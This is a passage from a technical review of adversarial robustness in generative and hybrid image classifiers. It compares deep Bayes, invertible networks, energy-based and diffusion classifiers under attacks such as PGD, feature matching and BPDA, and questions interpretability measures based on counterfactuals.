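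They therefore ran ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy for the true class, with 100 draws of z instead of 10. On the resulting images, the classifier with its original 10 draws had an accuracy below 5% for both datasets. The attack was not designed to evade the detector, which still caught only 20% of the altered digits and 10% of the altered photographs.

A simpler attack defeated the CIFAR-10 classifier and its detector together. It takes an ordinary image x_t from another class and searches within the budget for an x′ that minimises

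‖φ(x′) − φ(x_t)‖²

where φ(x) denotes the VGG16 features. Everything after VGG16 receives only the features, so the classifier and the detector treat x′ much as they would treat x_t. The attack never has to deal with the generative model at all, and it succeeded every time. Li and colleagues had warned that such an attack might exist.

On MNIST, each adversarial example had about a 90% chance of fooling both the classifier and the detector. To check whether the classifier's randomness explained the remaining 10%, Tramèr and colleagues fixed its random draws, which left its accuracy unchanged. They then ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss, stopping as soon as the image was misclassified and passed the detector, and the attack succeeded every time.

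They give no accuracy from before the re-test, so the "before" figures in this table come from Li and colleagues' own attacks.

| GBZ | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, original PGD | 32.5% | between 24.2% and 38.3% |
| Accuracy, original MIM (PGD with momentum) | 5.6% | between 29.1% and 43.5% |
| Accuracy, PGD on the cross-entropy | below 5% | below 5% |
| Success of the final attack against classifier and detector | about 90%, or 100% with fixed draws | 100% |

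The CIFAR-10 ranges are for features from the ninth convolutional layer (GBZ-CONV9), at the neighbouring budgets of 0.05 and 0.02. Tramèr and colleagues say only that the features come from an intermediate layer, but they note that the original attacks had not reduced accuracy to 0% even at 25/255. That rules out the version with features from the later FC1 layer, whose accuracy had already fallen to 0.1% at 0.05.

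On MNIST, the re-test hardly lowered the classifier's accuracy, because Li and colleagues had already reduced it to 5.6% by adding momentum to the attack, but it made the detector much less effective. In their tests, divergence detection had caught about 92% of the successful attacks at this budget, leaving 6% to 8% of all images both misclassified and accepted. The re-test raised that share to about 90%. On CIFAR-10, the classifier itself lost nearly all of its reported robustness.

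### What the four terms reveal about GBZ

The re-test also undermines the usual explanation for GBZ's apparent robustness, that it compares how well each class accounts for the image. That comparison depends on the reconstruction error, ‖x − x*‖², one of the terms that hardly differed between classes. The label came almost entirely from the second decoder, p(y|z), a small discriminative network.

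Random sampling may also explain why attacks on the full score worked so badly. The classifier draws z separately for each candidate class, so the reconstruction errors of two classes differ by chance even when neither class fits the image better. Much of the attack's optimisation then responds to this chance difference. Tramèr and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the attack worked once the other terms were removed.

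The generative part could still have helped indirectly, because training forced z to hold enough information to rebuild the image, which may have made z harder to manipulate. This criticism does not apply to GFY and GBY, which have no network that predicts the label from z, so the classes must differ in the image term or the latent terms. But both had accuracy below 10% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 even under the original attacks.

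### How large is ε?

Almost five years after the re-test, Zhao and colleagues used GBZ-CONV9 as the main baseline for their hybrid with a causal graph. Their preprint does not cite the re-test. They attacked every model with FGSM and PGD, standard attacks of the kind that had overstated GBZ's robustness. They report no AutoAttack results, no attack designed for their own classifier and no averaging over draws, and they leave black-box attacks to future work. The hybrid could therefore be outperforming GBZ-CONV9 only because it is harder to attack with standard PGD.

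It is also unclear how strong their PGD was. If ε is an L2 budget, as Zhao and colleagues' use of the L2 norm suggests, even their largest value, 0.2, allows only very small changes. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so an L2 length of 0.1 is a root-mean-square change of

0.1 / √3,072 = 0.0018, or 0.46/255, per value

which is less than half a step of an 8-bit image. If ε is an L∞ budget, 0.1 lets the attacker change every value by 25.5/255.

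In the 2023 study of the same design, Pisu and colleagues describe ε as the size of each attack step, which gives a third reading. They write that the result is projected into a set that "can be" L2 or L∞, but they do not give the set's radius. The table compares the possible meanings of ε = 0.1 with the two budgets that RobustBench uses.

| | Greatest L2 length | Root-mean-square change per value |
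| --- | --- | --- |
| ε = 0.1 as an L2 budget | 0.1 | 0.46/255 |
| ε = 0.1 as an L2 step, 30 steps, no other limit | 3.0 | 13.8/255 |
| ε = 0.1 as an L∞ budget | 5.5 | 25.5/255 |
| RobustBench, L2 budget of 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| RobustBench, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 1.7 | 8/255 |

The hybrid's accuracy of about 50% at ε = 0.1 is poor if ε is an L2 budget. The adversarially trained network that Augustin and colleagues tested kept 70.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5, five times as large. Since PGD can only overestimate robust accuracy, the hybrid's PGD result would then be enough to show that it is less robust than adversarial training.

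The hybrid's result would be very surprising for an L∞ budget. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy at 8/255, and the hybrid would have done better at more than three times that budget without training on attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of another defence over a much smaller gap, when it kept 30.4% accuracy at a budget where a leading adversarially trained network kept 27.8%.

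The results for plain VGG16 help to narrow down the meaning of ε. Pisu and colleagues report that PGD with ε = 0.01 cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 20%. Li and colleagues got 18.8% for their VGG16 with an L∞ budget of 0.01, which allows changes with an L2 length of up to 0.55. An L2 budget of 0.01 does not fit Pisu and colleagues' figure well, because changes 55 times shorter are very unlikely to do the same damage. An L∞ budget of 0.01 fits it well, and so does an L2 step of 0.01, since 30 such steps could add up to 0.3.

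The preprint's results are so close to the 2023 results that ε probably had the same meaning in both. If so, an L2 budget, though the natural reading of the preprint, is the least likely of the three. The hybrid's robustness would then look implausibly high rather than too low to matter. Confirming what ε meant would require the attack code.

### Thirty steps that go nowhere

The FGSM results suggest masking but don't settle the matter either. At ε = 0.2, FGSM moves every value in the image by 51/255, which Pisu and colleagues regarded as about the limit before the changes become too obvious. The hybrid still lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy.

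Zhao and colleagues also repeated the FGSM step and counted how many steps it took to bring accuracy down to 40%. VGG16's accuracy fell that far after one step, and GBZ-CONV9's after five on CIFAR-10. The hybrid's accuracy was still above 40% after the maximum of 30 steps on both CIFAR sets, although PGD had lowered it much further than single-step FGSM. Zhao and colleagues took the slow decline under repeated FGSM as evidence that the hybrid is interpretable.

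However, iterated FGSM and PGD are nearly the same algorithm. In the usual versions, the main difference is that PGD starts from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. Tramèr and colleagues call the two extremely similar and expect that if one fails, the other probably will too. A large gap between their results therefore needs an explanation.

If ε is an L2 budget for PGD and an L∞ budget for FGSM, the gap is proof of masking. No pixel value can change by more than the L2 norm of the whole perturbation, so every image within an L2 distance of ε is also within an L∞ distance of ε. Iterated FGSM could therefore have reached any adversarial example that PGD found at the same ε. If it missed one after 30 steps, the attack was too weak. If ε is instead a step size, the two attacks may have had different budgets, and the comparison is weak evidence about the model.

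Iterated FGSM could fail for several reasons, one of which is its step size. If each step is as large as the whole budget ε, a pixel that starts at value v can only be at v − ε, v or v + ε. The attack may then jump between these values for 30 steps and miss adversarial examples between them. Smaller steps would avoid this.

Sampling noise could also be the cause. The sign function gives a pixel with almost no true gradient the same size step as one with a large gradient, so noise from the random draws spreads across the whole image. An L2 step preserves the relative sizes of the gradients, so noise affects it less. The hybrid may be noisier than GBZ because its published prediction rule also samples the perturbation variable m. The rounding problem described above is a third possible cause. If the gradient is exactly zero at the original image, an attack that starts there cannot move, but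 one with a random start might.

One could easily tell these explanations apart by shrinking the steps, averaging the gradient over 100 draws, or starting from a random point, and seeing which change lets iterated FGSM match PGD. Without these tests, the 30 steps measure how hard the model is to attack with one particular method, and can't be treated as a property of the model alone.

### Refuted claims and untested ones

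Tramèr and colleagues showed that GBZ is not robust in the settings they tested, but they did not attack it at smaller perturbation budgets, in L2, or on the set of aeroplane and frog images. They also did not re-test logit detection, which rejects an image that is improbable as a member of its assigned class. In Li and colleagues' tests on MNIST at ε = 0.3, this rule caught 99.9% of the successful MIM attacks. An attack designed to evade logit detection might well succeed, but the attack that defeated divergence detection did not have to evade it.

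Analysis by synthesis, which searches each digit's model for the best match, also remains an open case. Tramèr and colleagues leave it to the reader to find out whether their attacks work on it. The attack on the cross-entropy can't be applied directly, because this method has no second decoder that reads the label from z. The same is true of deep CAMA and of Zhao and colleagues' hybrid.

The feature-matching attack threatens the hybrid much more directly. An attacker could give an image the VGG features of another class while barely changing its pixels. The hybrid also models the raw image, and that part of its score should still favour the original class, but it probably carries little weight, as the comparison with the 2023 design suggested. The attack would therefore probably work, but this is only a prediction, so the hybrid's robustness remains unproven, not disproved.

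The test would need few resources. Fixing the random draws, as in the re-test of GBZ, would make the hybrid deterministic. One could then run AutoAttack and feature matching at 8/255 on the shallow and deep versions, with an adversarially trained network for comparison. The same standard should apply to Zhao and colleagues' 2025 article in *Machine Learning*.

Until someone runs such a test, the record of similar defences is a reason for doubt. All thirteen defences in the 2020 study had passed peer review at major conferences, and most of their designers had tried some form of adaptive attack, but all thirteen lost much of their claimed accuracy under the study's attacks. Twelve of the teams acknowledged that these attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues still thought that some versions of the underlying ideas might improve robustness. *A Geometric Framework for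 Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) counts adversarial training among the few defences that have kept any advantage under attacks of this kind.

One such version of the hybrids would replace VGG16 with an adversarially trained network. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that it is hard to make one image match another's internal representation in such a network, so feature matching would probably fail. But the hybrid would then depend on adversarial training, which it was meant to make unnecessary. The generative part would be justified only if the hybrid were more robust than the adversarially trained network alone.

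## Whether larger generative classifiers are robust

Deep Bayes and the hybrids rely on small variational autoencoders, which model photographs poorly. A much better generative model might succeed where they failed, although Fetaya and colleagues' counterexample shows that even a nearly perfect one doesn't guarantee robustness. Researchers have since built classifiers from invertible networks, energy-based models and diffusion models, several of which also generate convincing photographs.

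### Invertible networks on ImageNet

An invertible network is a flow model, the kind of exact-likelihood model that Fetaya and colleagues tested. It maps an image x to a latent vector z = f(x) with as many dimensions as the image has pixel values. Every step is reversible, so no information is lost. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues, 2021) applied such a network to ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Earlier classifiers of this kind had been used only on images up to the 32 × 32 pixels of CIFAR-100.

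Each class y has a Gaussian in latent space, centred on a point μ_y, so

log p(x|y) = −½ ‖f(x) − μ_y‖² + log |det J(x)| + constant

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f expands or compresses the space around x.

Fetaya and colleagues found that models like this classify badly when trained only to maximise likelihood. Mackowiak and colleagues therefore minimised L_X + β L_Y, where L_X is low when the image is probable under the mixture of all classes, and L_Y is an ordinary classification loss. Accuracy rose from 67.3% at β = 1 to 76.3% when they used L_Y alone, close to the 77.4% of a standard ResNet-50. The model of the images got worse as β increased.

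The formula also shows how little of the likelihood affects the label. The determinant is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, and so does ‖f(x)‖² once one multiplies out the square. If the classes are equally common, the score that remains is

μ_y · f(x) − ½ ‖μ_y‖²

which is linear in the latent vector, like the last layer of an ordinary network. Any extra robustness must therefore come from what likelihood training does to f.

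The explanations come directly from the model. An image between two neighbouring class centres is ambiguous, while one far from every centre is unlike the training images. The model can also divide the logarithm of the class probability exactly among regions of the image. For a photograph of a limpkin, a wading bird, the head supported the correct label, but the feathers were more typical of a vulture or an eagle.

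Mackowiak and colleagues found that a Carlini–Wagner L2 attack aimed at a chosen wrong label needed roughly twice as large a change to fool their generative classifier as to fool the ResNet-50. When the attack also had to evade a detector of unusual likelihoods, it needed still larger changes, and the detector still caught some of them. But they measured the size of successful changes, not accuracy under a fixed limit on their size, so the result does not show how many images would still be classified correctly in a standard test. The same kind of attack had also searched poorly against deep Bayes, so smaller changes than those it found may succeed.

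They concluded that the immunity others had reported on simple datasets does not carry over to ImageNet, and did not claim to have solved the problem. The invertible networks also did worse than the ResNet-50 on images degraded by noise, blur or fog. On a standard measure of errors on such images, the ResNet-50 scored 78.2 and the invertible networks between 83.1 and 98.5. The score was worst at β = 1, the setting that put the most weight on modelling the images.

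### Reading a density from class scores

An ordinary classifier already produces one logit per class, f(x)[y]. The Joint Energy Model (JEM), which Grathwohl and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats these logits as a density over images and labels. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, write it as

p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

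where Z is a sum over every class and every possible image. Nobody can compute Z, but it is the same for all images and cancels when one divides the first line by the second. The result is p(y|x), the ordinary softmax.

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so ordinary training makes no direct use of the logits' overall level. JEM uses that level to model images, by raising the probability of real images and lowering that of images the model itself generates. Generating them takes many noisy gradient steps, and the training is unstable.

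JEM matched human judgements of CIFAR-10 images better than any other model tested in Golan and colleagues' experiments with controversial stimuli, but it is not robust. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, found that AutoAttack cut a JEM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.9% to 8.2% at an L∞ budget of 8/255. At an L2 budget of 0.5, they measured an accuracy of 26.4%, while Yin and colleagues list 40.5%. Both are far below the 75.7% that Yin and colleagues give for an adversarially trained network.

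Better image generation has not fixed this. The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. SADA-JEM, a later variant of JEM, improved the FID on CIFAR-10 from 38.4 to 9.4, but its robust accuracy was only 31.9% in Yin and colleagues' comparison. EGC, a hybrid that uses diffusion, has an FID of 6.05 on ImageNet, but its accuracy at an L2 budget of 3.0 is 13.6%, compared with 40.0% for a much smaller adversarially trained ResNet-50.

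### How much of the robustness comes from adversarial training

Yin and colleagues' own method, dual adversarial training (DAT), uses PGD in both its classification part and its generative part. The classification part is ordinary adversarial training. The generative part starts from unrelated images, uses PGD to alter them so that the model assigns them a higher probability, and trains the model to distinguish the altered images from real ones. They added adversarial training to the classification part because the generative part alone left the classifier less robust than an adversarially trained one.

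The robustness of DAT models comes from adversarial training, and the generative part adds almost nothing to it. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 75.75% with the generative part and 75.73% without it. On ImageNet, adding the generative part changed robust accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points for a ResNet-50 and a wider ResNet, and reduced clean accuracy by 3.6 and 6.8 points. On CIFAR-100, DAT was slightly less robust than adversarial training alone (45.9% against 47.8%) and less accurate on clean images.

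The result for ConvNeXt-Large, a more modern network, looks like an exception, since DAT has a robust accuracy of 56.4% on ImageNet and the baseline has 33.4%. However, the baseline was trained against L∞ attacks and the test used L2 attacks, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the generative part.

Using more PGD steps in the generative part made the models less robust. For the CIFAR-10 model, going from 40 steps to 50 improved the FID from 9.1 to 7.6 but lowered robust accuracy by 1.1 points. For the wider ResNet on ImageNet, going from 30 steps to 65 improved the FID from 6.2 to 4.9 but lowered robust accuracy by 5.1 points.

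DAT is also a weaker test of the generative argument than its name might suggest. Yin and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, their training gives equal density to every image that could occur in the data, so the model learns which images are possible but not how probable each one is. On those images, its logits then become log p(y|x), which is what a discriminative classifier estimates.

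The generative part does improve counterfactual explanations. Yin and colleagues compared DAT with RATIO, Augustin and colleagues' adversarial training method. To reach a confidence of about 0.89 in the target class, RATIO needed an L2 budget of 8 and produced images with an FID of 43.2, while DAT needed a budget of only 4 and produced images with an FID of 25.5. The two methods' robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 were almost the same, at 76.3% and 75.8%. So explanations can become much more realistic without any gain in robustness.

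### Classifying by denoising

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, it receives an image x mixed with Gaussian noise ε,

x_t = √α_t x + σ_t ε

where a larger t means more noise, and learns to predict ε. If the model also receives a label y, its prediction ε_θ(x_t, t, y) should be better when the label is right, because knowing that a blurred shape is a frog makes it easier to tell frog from noise.

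This error gives a lower bound on the likelihood, much like the ELBO of a variational autoencoder:

log p(x|y) ≥ −E[ w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖² ] + constant

The average is over noise and noise levels, and w_t is the weight on each level. Chen and colleagues' diffusion classifier measures the error for each class and applies a softmax to the negative errors. The labels are reliable if the bound is about equally tight for every class.

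Chen and colleagues first derived the ideal model for a finite set of images. Its noise predictor compares the noisy input with every stored image of the class and gives the nearest ones the most weight. This ideal classifier kept 100% accuracy under AutoAttack. But its stored images included the test images with their correct labels, and an L∞ change of 8/255 moves a CIFAR image by at most about 1.7 in L2. The classifier only had to match each attacked image to its stored original, so the result is weak evidence of robustness on new images.

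The real diffusion classifier had a clean accuracy of 93.6%. Under attack, its accuracy was 77.0% at an L2 budget of 0.5 but only 35.9% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, which is still well above JEM's. Chen and colleagues attacked this version directly with AutoAttack.

A good generative model is evidently not enough for robustness. Chen and colleagues also tested an earlier score-based generative classifier. It uses a closely related model, computes log p(x|y) by integration and then applies Bayes' theorem. Its clean accuracy was 95.0%, but its robust accuracy was 0% under every attack. The diffusion classifier may be more robust because it averages its scores over many noisy copies of the image, which could make the scores change more slowly as the image changes.

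A side experiment gives better evidence that the training objective matters. To avoid running the model separately for each class, Chen and colleagues built a network that predicts the noise for all classes at once. When they trained it with an ordinary classification loss, it classified 82.5% of test images correctly but had 0% robust accuracy, and it could no longer generate images. When they trained it to copy the predictions of an existing diffusion model, it became a robust classifier. Both networks had the same architecture, so architecture alone cannot explain the robustness. The 0% result also shows that their attack could break a network with this architecture.

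### Moving the image before classifying it

To improve on 35.9%, Chen and colleagues added a step before classification. Their robust diffusion classifier (RDC) takes five gradient steps to lower the image's denoising error, computed without a class label, and changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 in total. This is intended to undo the attack by making the image more probable under the model.

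This step raised accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255 to 75.7% but lowered clean accuracy to 89.9%. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison, trained partly on images generated by a diffusion model, reached 70.9% at the same budget. Under L2 attacks, RDC reached 82.0%, while a version of that network trained against L2 attacks reached 84.8%.

The largest difference was on attacks that the adversarially trained networks were not trained on. StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values, reduced these networks' accuracy to about 5% or less, while RDC's accuracy was 89.5%. RDC's figure may be too high, because the diffusion classifier without the extra step had exactly the same accuracy under StAdv as on clean images, so the attack may not have searched properly.

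RDC takes 1.43 seconds to classify an image, compared with 0.01 for an adversarially trained network. Classifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images once would take about four hours on the graphics card Chen and colleagues used, and an attack must run the classifier many times per image. They therefore tested 512 randomly chosen images. With that sample size, RDC's accuracy of 75.7% has a 95% margin of error of about ±3.7 points, so its 4.8-point lead over adversarial training is less certain than it looks. Using the same images for both classifiers reduces the uncertainty somewhat.

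### How strong were the attacks on RDC?

The extra step makes RDC hard to attack because an exact gradient has to pass through all five of its updates, each itself a gradient calculation, and this needs too much memory. Chen and colleagues instead used a standard approximation called BPDA, which runs the extra step normally but computes gradients as if it left the image unchanged.

They could check this approximation only for a version with one step instead of five. Attacks using the exact gradient reduced its accuracy to 69.5%, and attacks using BPDA reduced it to 69.9%. The close match is reassuring, but errors could build up over five steps, so the 75.7% is less certain than the 35.9% for the version without the step.

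Two other adaptive attacks did no better. One looked for wrong labels on images that already had a low denoising error, and reduced RDC's accuracy to 77.5%. The other tried to match the class scores of an image from another class, as Tramèr and colleagues had done against a different defence. RDC's accuracy under that attack was 90.0%, slightly higher than on clean images, so the attack evidently failed and provides little evidence about RDC's robustness.

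Each step uses a random noise level, and this randomness could also hide weaknesses. Chen and colleagues tried averaging over all noise levels instead. Robust accuracy then fell from 71.7% to 2.3% when an ordinary network classified the resulting images, but was still 73.2% when the diffusion classifier did. This suggests that the diffusion classifier contributes robustness beyond any benefit from a noisy first step. They also found that its gradients barely changed from one run to the next.

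A certificate is a proof that no change within some radius can alter the label, so it does not depend on the strength of an attack. The 75.7% is not a certified figure, but Chen and colleagues cite later work of their own that analyses such guarantees for diffusion classifiers.

### CausalDiff

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CausalDiff*, combined a diffusion model with a causal graph. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who built deep CAMA.) Their graph has two latent variables: S, the features that determine the label, and Z, everything else in the image, such as background or fur colour. The joint probability is

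p(x, y, s, z) = p(s) p(z) p(y|s) p(x|s, z)

The label is therefore an effect of S and does not produce the image, whereas in deep CAMA it does. Adding Z to GBZ, the deep Bayes classifier that Tramèr and colleagues broke, gives nearly the same structure. The graph has no variable for the perturbation, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues wanted a defence that did not depend on the type of attack.

Training has to separate S from Z. It maximises

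I(X; S, Z) + I(Y; S) − I(S; Z) − λ I(X; S, Z)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term makes S and Z describe the image, and the second makes S predict the label. The third penalises overlap between S and Z. The last limits how much detail they retain, and although it has the same form as the first, training estimates the two in different ways.

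CausalDiff classifies an image in three stages. It first adjusts the image to lower its denoising error, much as RDC does. It then searches for the values of s and z that best help the diffusion model denoise the image. Finally, a classifier predicts the label from s. The label therefore comes from a discriminative network, as it largely did in GBZ, and not from comparing p(x|y) between classes.

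On CIFAR-10, CausalDiff's clean accuracy was 90.2%. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 83.0% at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 86.3% at an L2 budget of 0.5. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under attack was 56.3%, slightly higher than RDC's 53.1%, but its clean accuracy was much lower (65.6% against 80.5%). On a set of German traffic signs, its accuracy under attack was 80.9%, against 74.8% for the best adversarially trained network. CausalDiff took about five seconds per image, roughly 450 times as long as an ordinary network.

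The same comparison includes deep CAMA, which Tramèr and colleagues had not re-tested. Its causal graph has a variable for the attacker's change, but that did not protect the model from AutoAttack, which reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32.2% to 3.4% under L∞ attacks and 5.5% under L2 attacks.

### What the causal separation adds

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested their method with parts removed. Accuracy under L∞ attack was 69.1% without the first stage, and 65.0% when they also removed the training penalty on overlap between S and Z. The causal separation therefore added about four points. Their percentages are consistent with a test set of 512 images, and a difference of that size on so few images could easily be due to chance.

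The search had a far larger effect. When an encoder estimated s directly instead, clean accuracy was 92.0% but robust accuracy was 0%. With the search, and still without the first stage, robust accuracy was 69.1%. This fits Kilbertus and colleagues' argument for searching for causes, which analysis by synthesis also does.

A less favourable explanation for the rise from 0% to 69.1% is that the search hides the gradient from the attack. The search starts from the encoder's estimate of s and takes only ten steps, with a learning rate of 0.00001. With a constant gradient and a typical momentum of 0.9, it would move s by about 0.0004 times the gradient. Unless the gradients are very large, s hardly moves, so an image that fools the encoder should usually fool the full classifier too.

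One could distinguish these explanations by creating adversarial examples for the encoder version and testing them on the version with the search. If most still worked, the robustness would be largely an illusion, whereas if most failed, the search would have corrected them. AutoAttack's gradient-free component provides some protection against hidden gradients, but this test would be a more direct check.

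Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial data that followed their graph. They drew eight-dimensional s and z from normal distributions and multiplied them by a random matrix to get x. The label depended on whether a weighted sum of s was above its median. At an L∞ budget of 6.4, a model that separated s from z kept at least 71.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 61.4% for one with a single latent variable. An ordinary classifier's accuracy had already fallen to 0% at a budget of 1.2.

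A budget of 6.4 may be too large for 71.8% to be credible. Changing s by about 0.8 is enough to change the true label of an average point. If the entries of the random matrix have a standard deviation of 1, this shifts each coordinate of x by about 0.8, and rarely by more than 2 or 3. An attacker with that budget could then turn nearly every point into a genuine member of the other class, and an accurate classifier would have to change its prediction. Unless the matrix had much larger entries, PGD missed many changes that would have worked.

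### Comparing the figures

Figures in this table are comparable only if they share a dataset, norm and budget. An asterisk marks figures that need further care in comparisons even when all three match.

| Classifier | Dataset | Norm and budget | Attack | Robust accuracy | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invertible network | ImageNet | L2, no fixed budget | Carlini–Wagner | not measured* | Mackowiak and colleagues |
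| DAT, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | L2, 3.0 | AutoAttack | 40.0% | Yin and colleagues |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | L2, 3.0 | AutoAttack | 40.0% | Yin and colleagues |
| JEM | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | AutoAttack | 26.4%* | Chen and colleagues |
| DAT | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | AutoAttack | 75.8%* | Yin and colleagues |
| RDC | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | AutoAttack with BPDA | 82.0%* | Chen and colleagues |
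| Adversarial training with generated images | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | AutoAttack | 84.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| CausalDiff | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | AutoAttack | 86.3%* | Zhang, Chen and colleagues |
| Deep CAMA | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 3.4% | Zhang, Chen and colleagues |
| JEM | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 8.2% | Chen and colleagues |
| Diffusion classifier | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 35.9% | Chen and colleagues |
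| Adversarial training with generated images | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 70.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| RDC | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack with BPDA | 75.7%* | Chen and colleagues |
| CausalDiff | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 83.0%* | Zhang, Chen and colleagues |

For the invertible network, the only result is that the size of the change doubled. The JEM figure conflicts with Yin and colleagues' 40.5%. The adversarially trained networks in Chen and colleagues' tests also learned from generated images, so the fair comparison for DAT is with its own baseline, which kept 75.7%.

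The asterisks on RDC and CausalDiff matter most because these are the only generative methods here that beat adversarial training. BPDA can be much too weak an attack against defences of this kind. DiffPure, an earlier defence, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before an ordinary network classifies the result. Zhang, Chen and colleagues list its accuracy as 81.4% under BPDA with averaged gradients, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Chen and colleagues reduced it to 44.5% at the same budget by using exact gradients and a larger step size.

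Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested CausalDiff by passing gradients through the whole pipeline, which is a better test than BPDA. This reduced accuracy to 83.0%, compared with 88.5% under BPDA. However, they do not mention averaging over random draws in their description of AutoAttack, and CausalDiff samples new noise each time it classifies an image. An attack that averages the exact gradient over many draws, combined with the encoder's adversarial examples, would be a harder test of CausalDiff's lead over adversarial training.

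## Do counterfactual measures of interpretability track resistance to attack?

Zhao and colleagues argue that their hybrid is robust because it is interpretable. They treat adversarial examples as counterfactuals, so they consider a model less interpretable if an attack quickly finds an adversarial example close to the original image. Their hybrid was hard to attack in their tests, so they count it as more interpretable than competing models.

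They use two counterfactual measures from a 2020 survey by Moraffah and colleagues. Proximity is the size of the change that alters the label the model assigns, and speed is the number of attack steps this takes. They also use ROAR (remove and retrain), which involves no attack.

### Proximity restates robust accuracy

Let r(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model mislabel image x, with r(x) = 0 if the model is already wrong. The robust accuracy A(ε) is the share of images for which r(x) is larger than the budget ε. It follows that

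average of r(x) = ∫ A(ε) dε, taken from ε = 0 upwards

For example, suppose three images have r values of 0, 1 and 2, which average 1. Robust accuracy is then 2/3 for budgets below 1 and 1/3 for budgets between 1 and 2, so the area under that curve is also 1.

A model with higher robust accuracy at every budget must therefore have a larger average r. The two would correlate perfectly even if interpretability had nothing to do with robustness. Measurement errors don't remove the correlation either. A weak attack misses the smallest changes, so it overstates both r and robust accuracy, and gradient masking also inflates both.

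Speed has a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues stop counting at 30 steps, so any model that still has more than 40% accuracy by then gets the maximum score. The hybrid was still above 40% under PGD on CIFAR-10 at both ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, so if the settings were the same, its speed must have been 30 at both values. Pisu and colleagues tested the earlier version of the hybrid in 2023, and their results fit this. Under PGD, it took more steps than its rivals at small ε but did not do well once ε exceeded about 0.1.

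Speed also depends on details of the attack that are unrelated to explanation. Halving the step size roughly doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same distance. Rescaling a model's outputs can also change its speed. Multiplying all of VGG16's class scores by 10,000 would leave every label unchanged, because the highest score would remain the highest. But rounding in the softmax would remove the gradient for most correctly classified images, so iterated FGSM could not alter them. VGG16's speed would rise from 1 step to the cap of 30, although the network would be no easier to understand.

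### What the counterfactual measures found

The table shows results for the three models that Zhao and colleagues compared on these measures, with some details from Pisu and colleagues. The hybrid in the table is the shallow version.

| | VGG16 | GBZ-CONV9 | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps of iterated FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 1 | up to 5 | 30 (the cap) |
| Steps of iterated FGSM, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 1 | 30 (the cap) |
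| Size of change, FGSM, CIFAR-10 | smallest | larger | larger |
| Size of change, PGD, both datasets | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |

The hybrid stands out only in the number of FGSM steps. That result fits badly with its PGD accuracy and may reflect a failed attack.

The perturbation sizes under FGSM are hard to interpret. A single FGSM step changes every pixel value by ε, except where the gradient is zero or the value is already at the end of its range, so its L2 length on a CIFAR image is about 55ε for any model. The sizes can't differ much between models at a given ε unless the attack takes more than one step. They may therefore come from the iterated attack, in which case they mostly repeat the information in the step counts. On CIFAR-100, Pisu and colleagues found no apparent difference between the hybrid and GBZ-CONV9 at small ε.

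Under PGD, the models differed very clearly in accuracy but hardly in proximity. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the perturbation builds up over 30 steps and hides the differences. A more basic reason is that PGD raises the loss as far as it can within a set limit on the perturbation, rather than minimising the change, so the perturbation usually ends up close to that limit on every model. Estimating r(x) requires an attack that minimises the change, such as Carlini–Wagner or the minimum-change attack in AutoAttack.

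Proximity should follow robust accuracy by definition, but it did not under the stronger attack because the experiment measured something else. The remaining agreement is between two rankings of three models, which would match by chance one time in six.

### Are adversarial examples explanations?

Even if r(x) were measured perfectly, a large value might not mean that a model is interpretable. Researchers who study counterfactual explanations normally prefer counterfactuals that are close to the original input, because these isolate what mattered to the decision. Zhao and colleagues agree that small changes and few steps make for high-quality counterfactuals, yet they count a model as less interpretable if it readily yields them. They also use "low proximity" to mean a small change when they introduce the measure and a large change when they report the results.

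The reversal makes some sense because people usually can't see the smallest change that alters an ordinary network's label, so a useful counterfactual for an image probably has to involve a larger one. But a large change can also be meaningless. If one model changes its label only when a 3 starts to look like a 9, and another only when the 3 disappears under static, they may have the same r(x), even though only the first gives people a useful explanation.

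Freiesleben makes this distinction precise. For a model f and an input x, he calls x′ an alternative if f(x′) ≠ f(x), and then defines

- a counterfactual as an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x
- an adversarial example as an alternative within a distance ε of x that the model misclassifies

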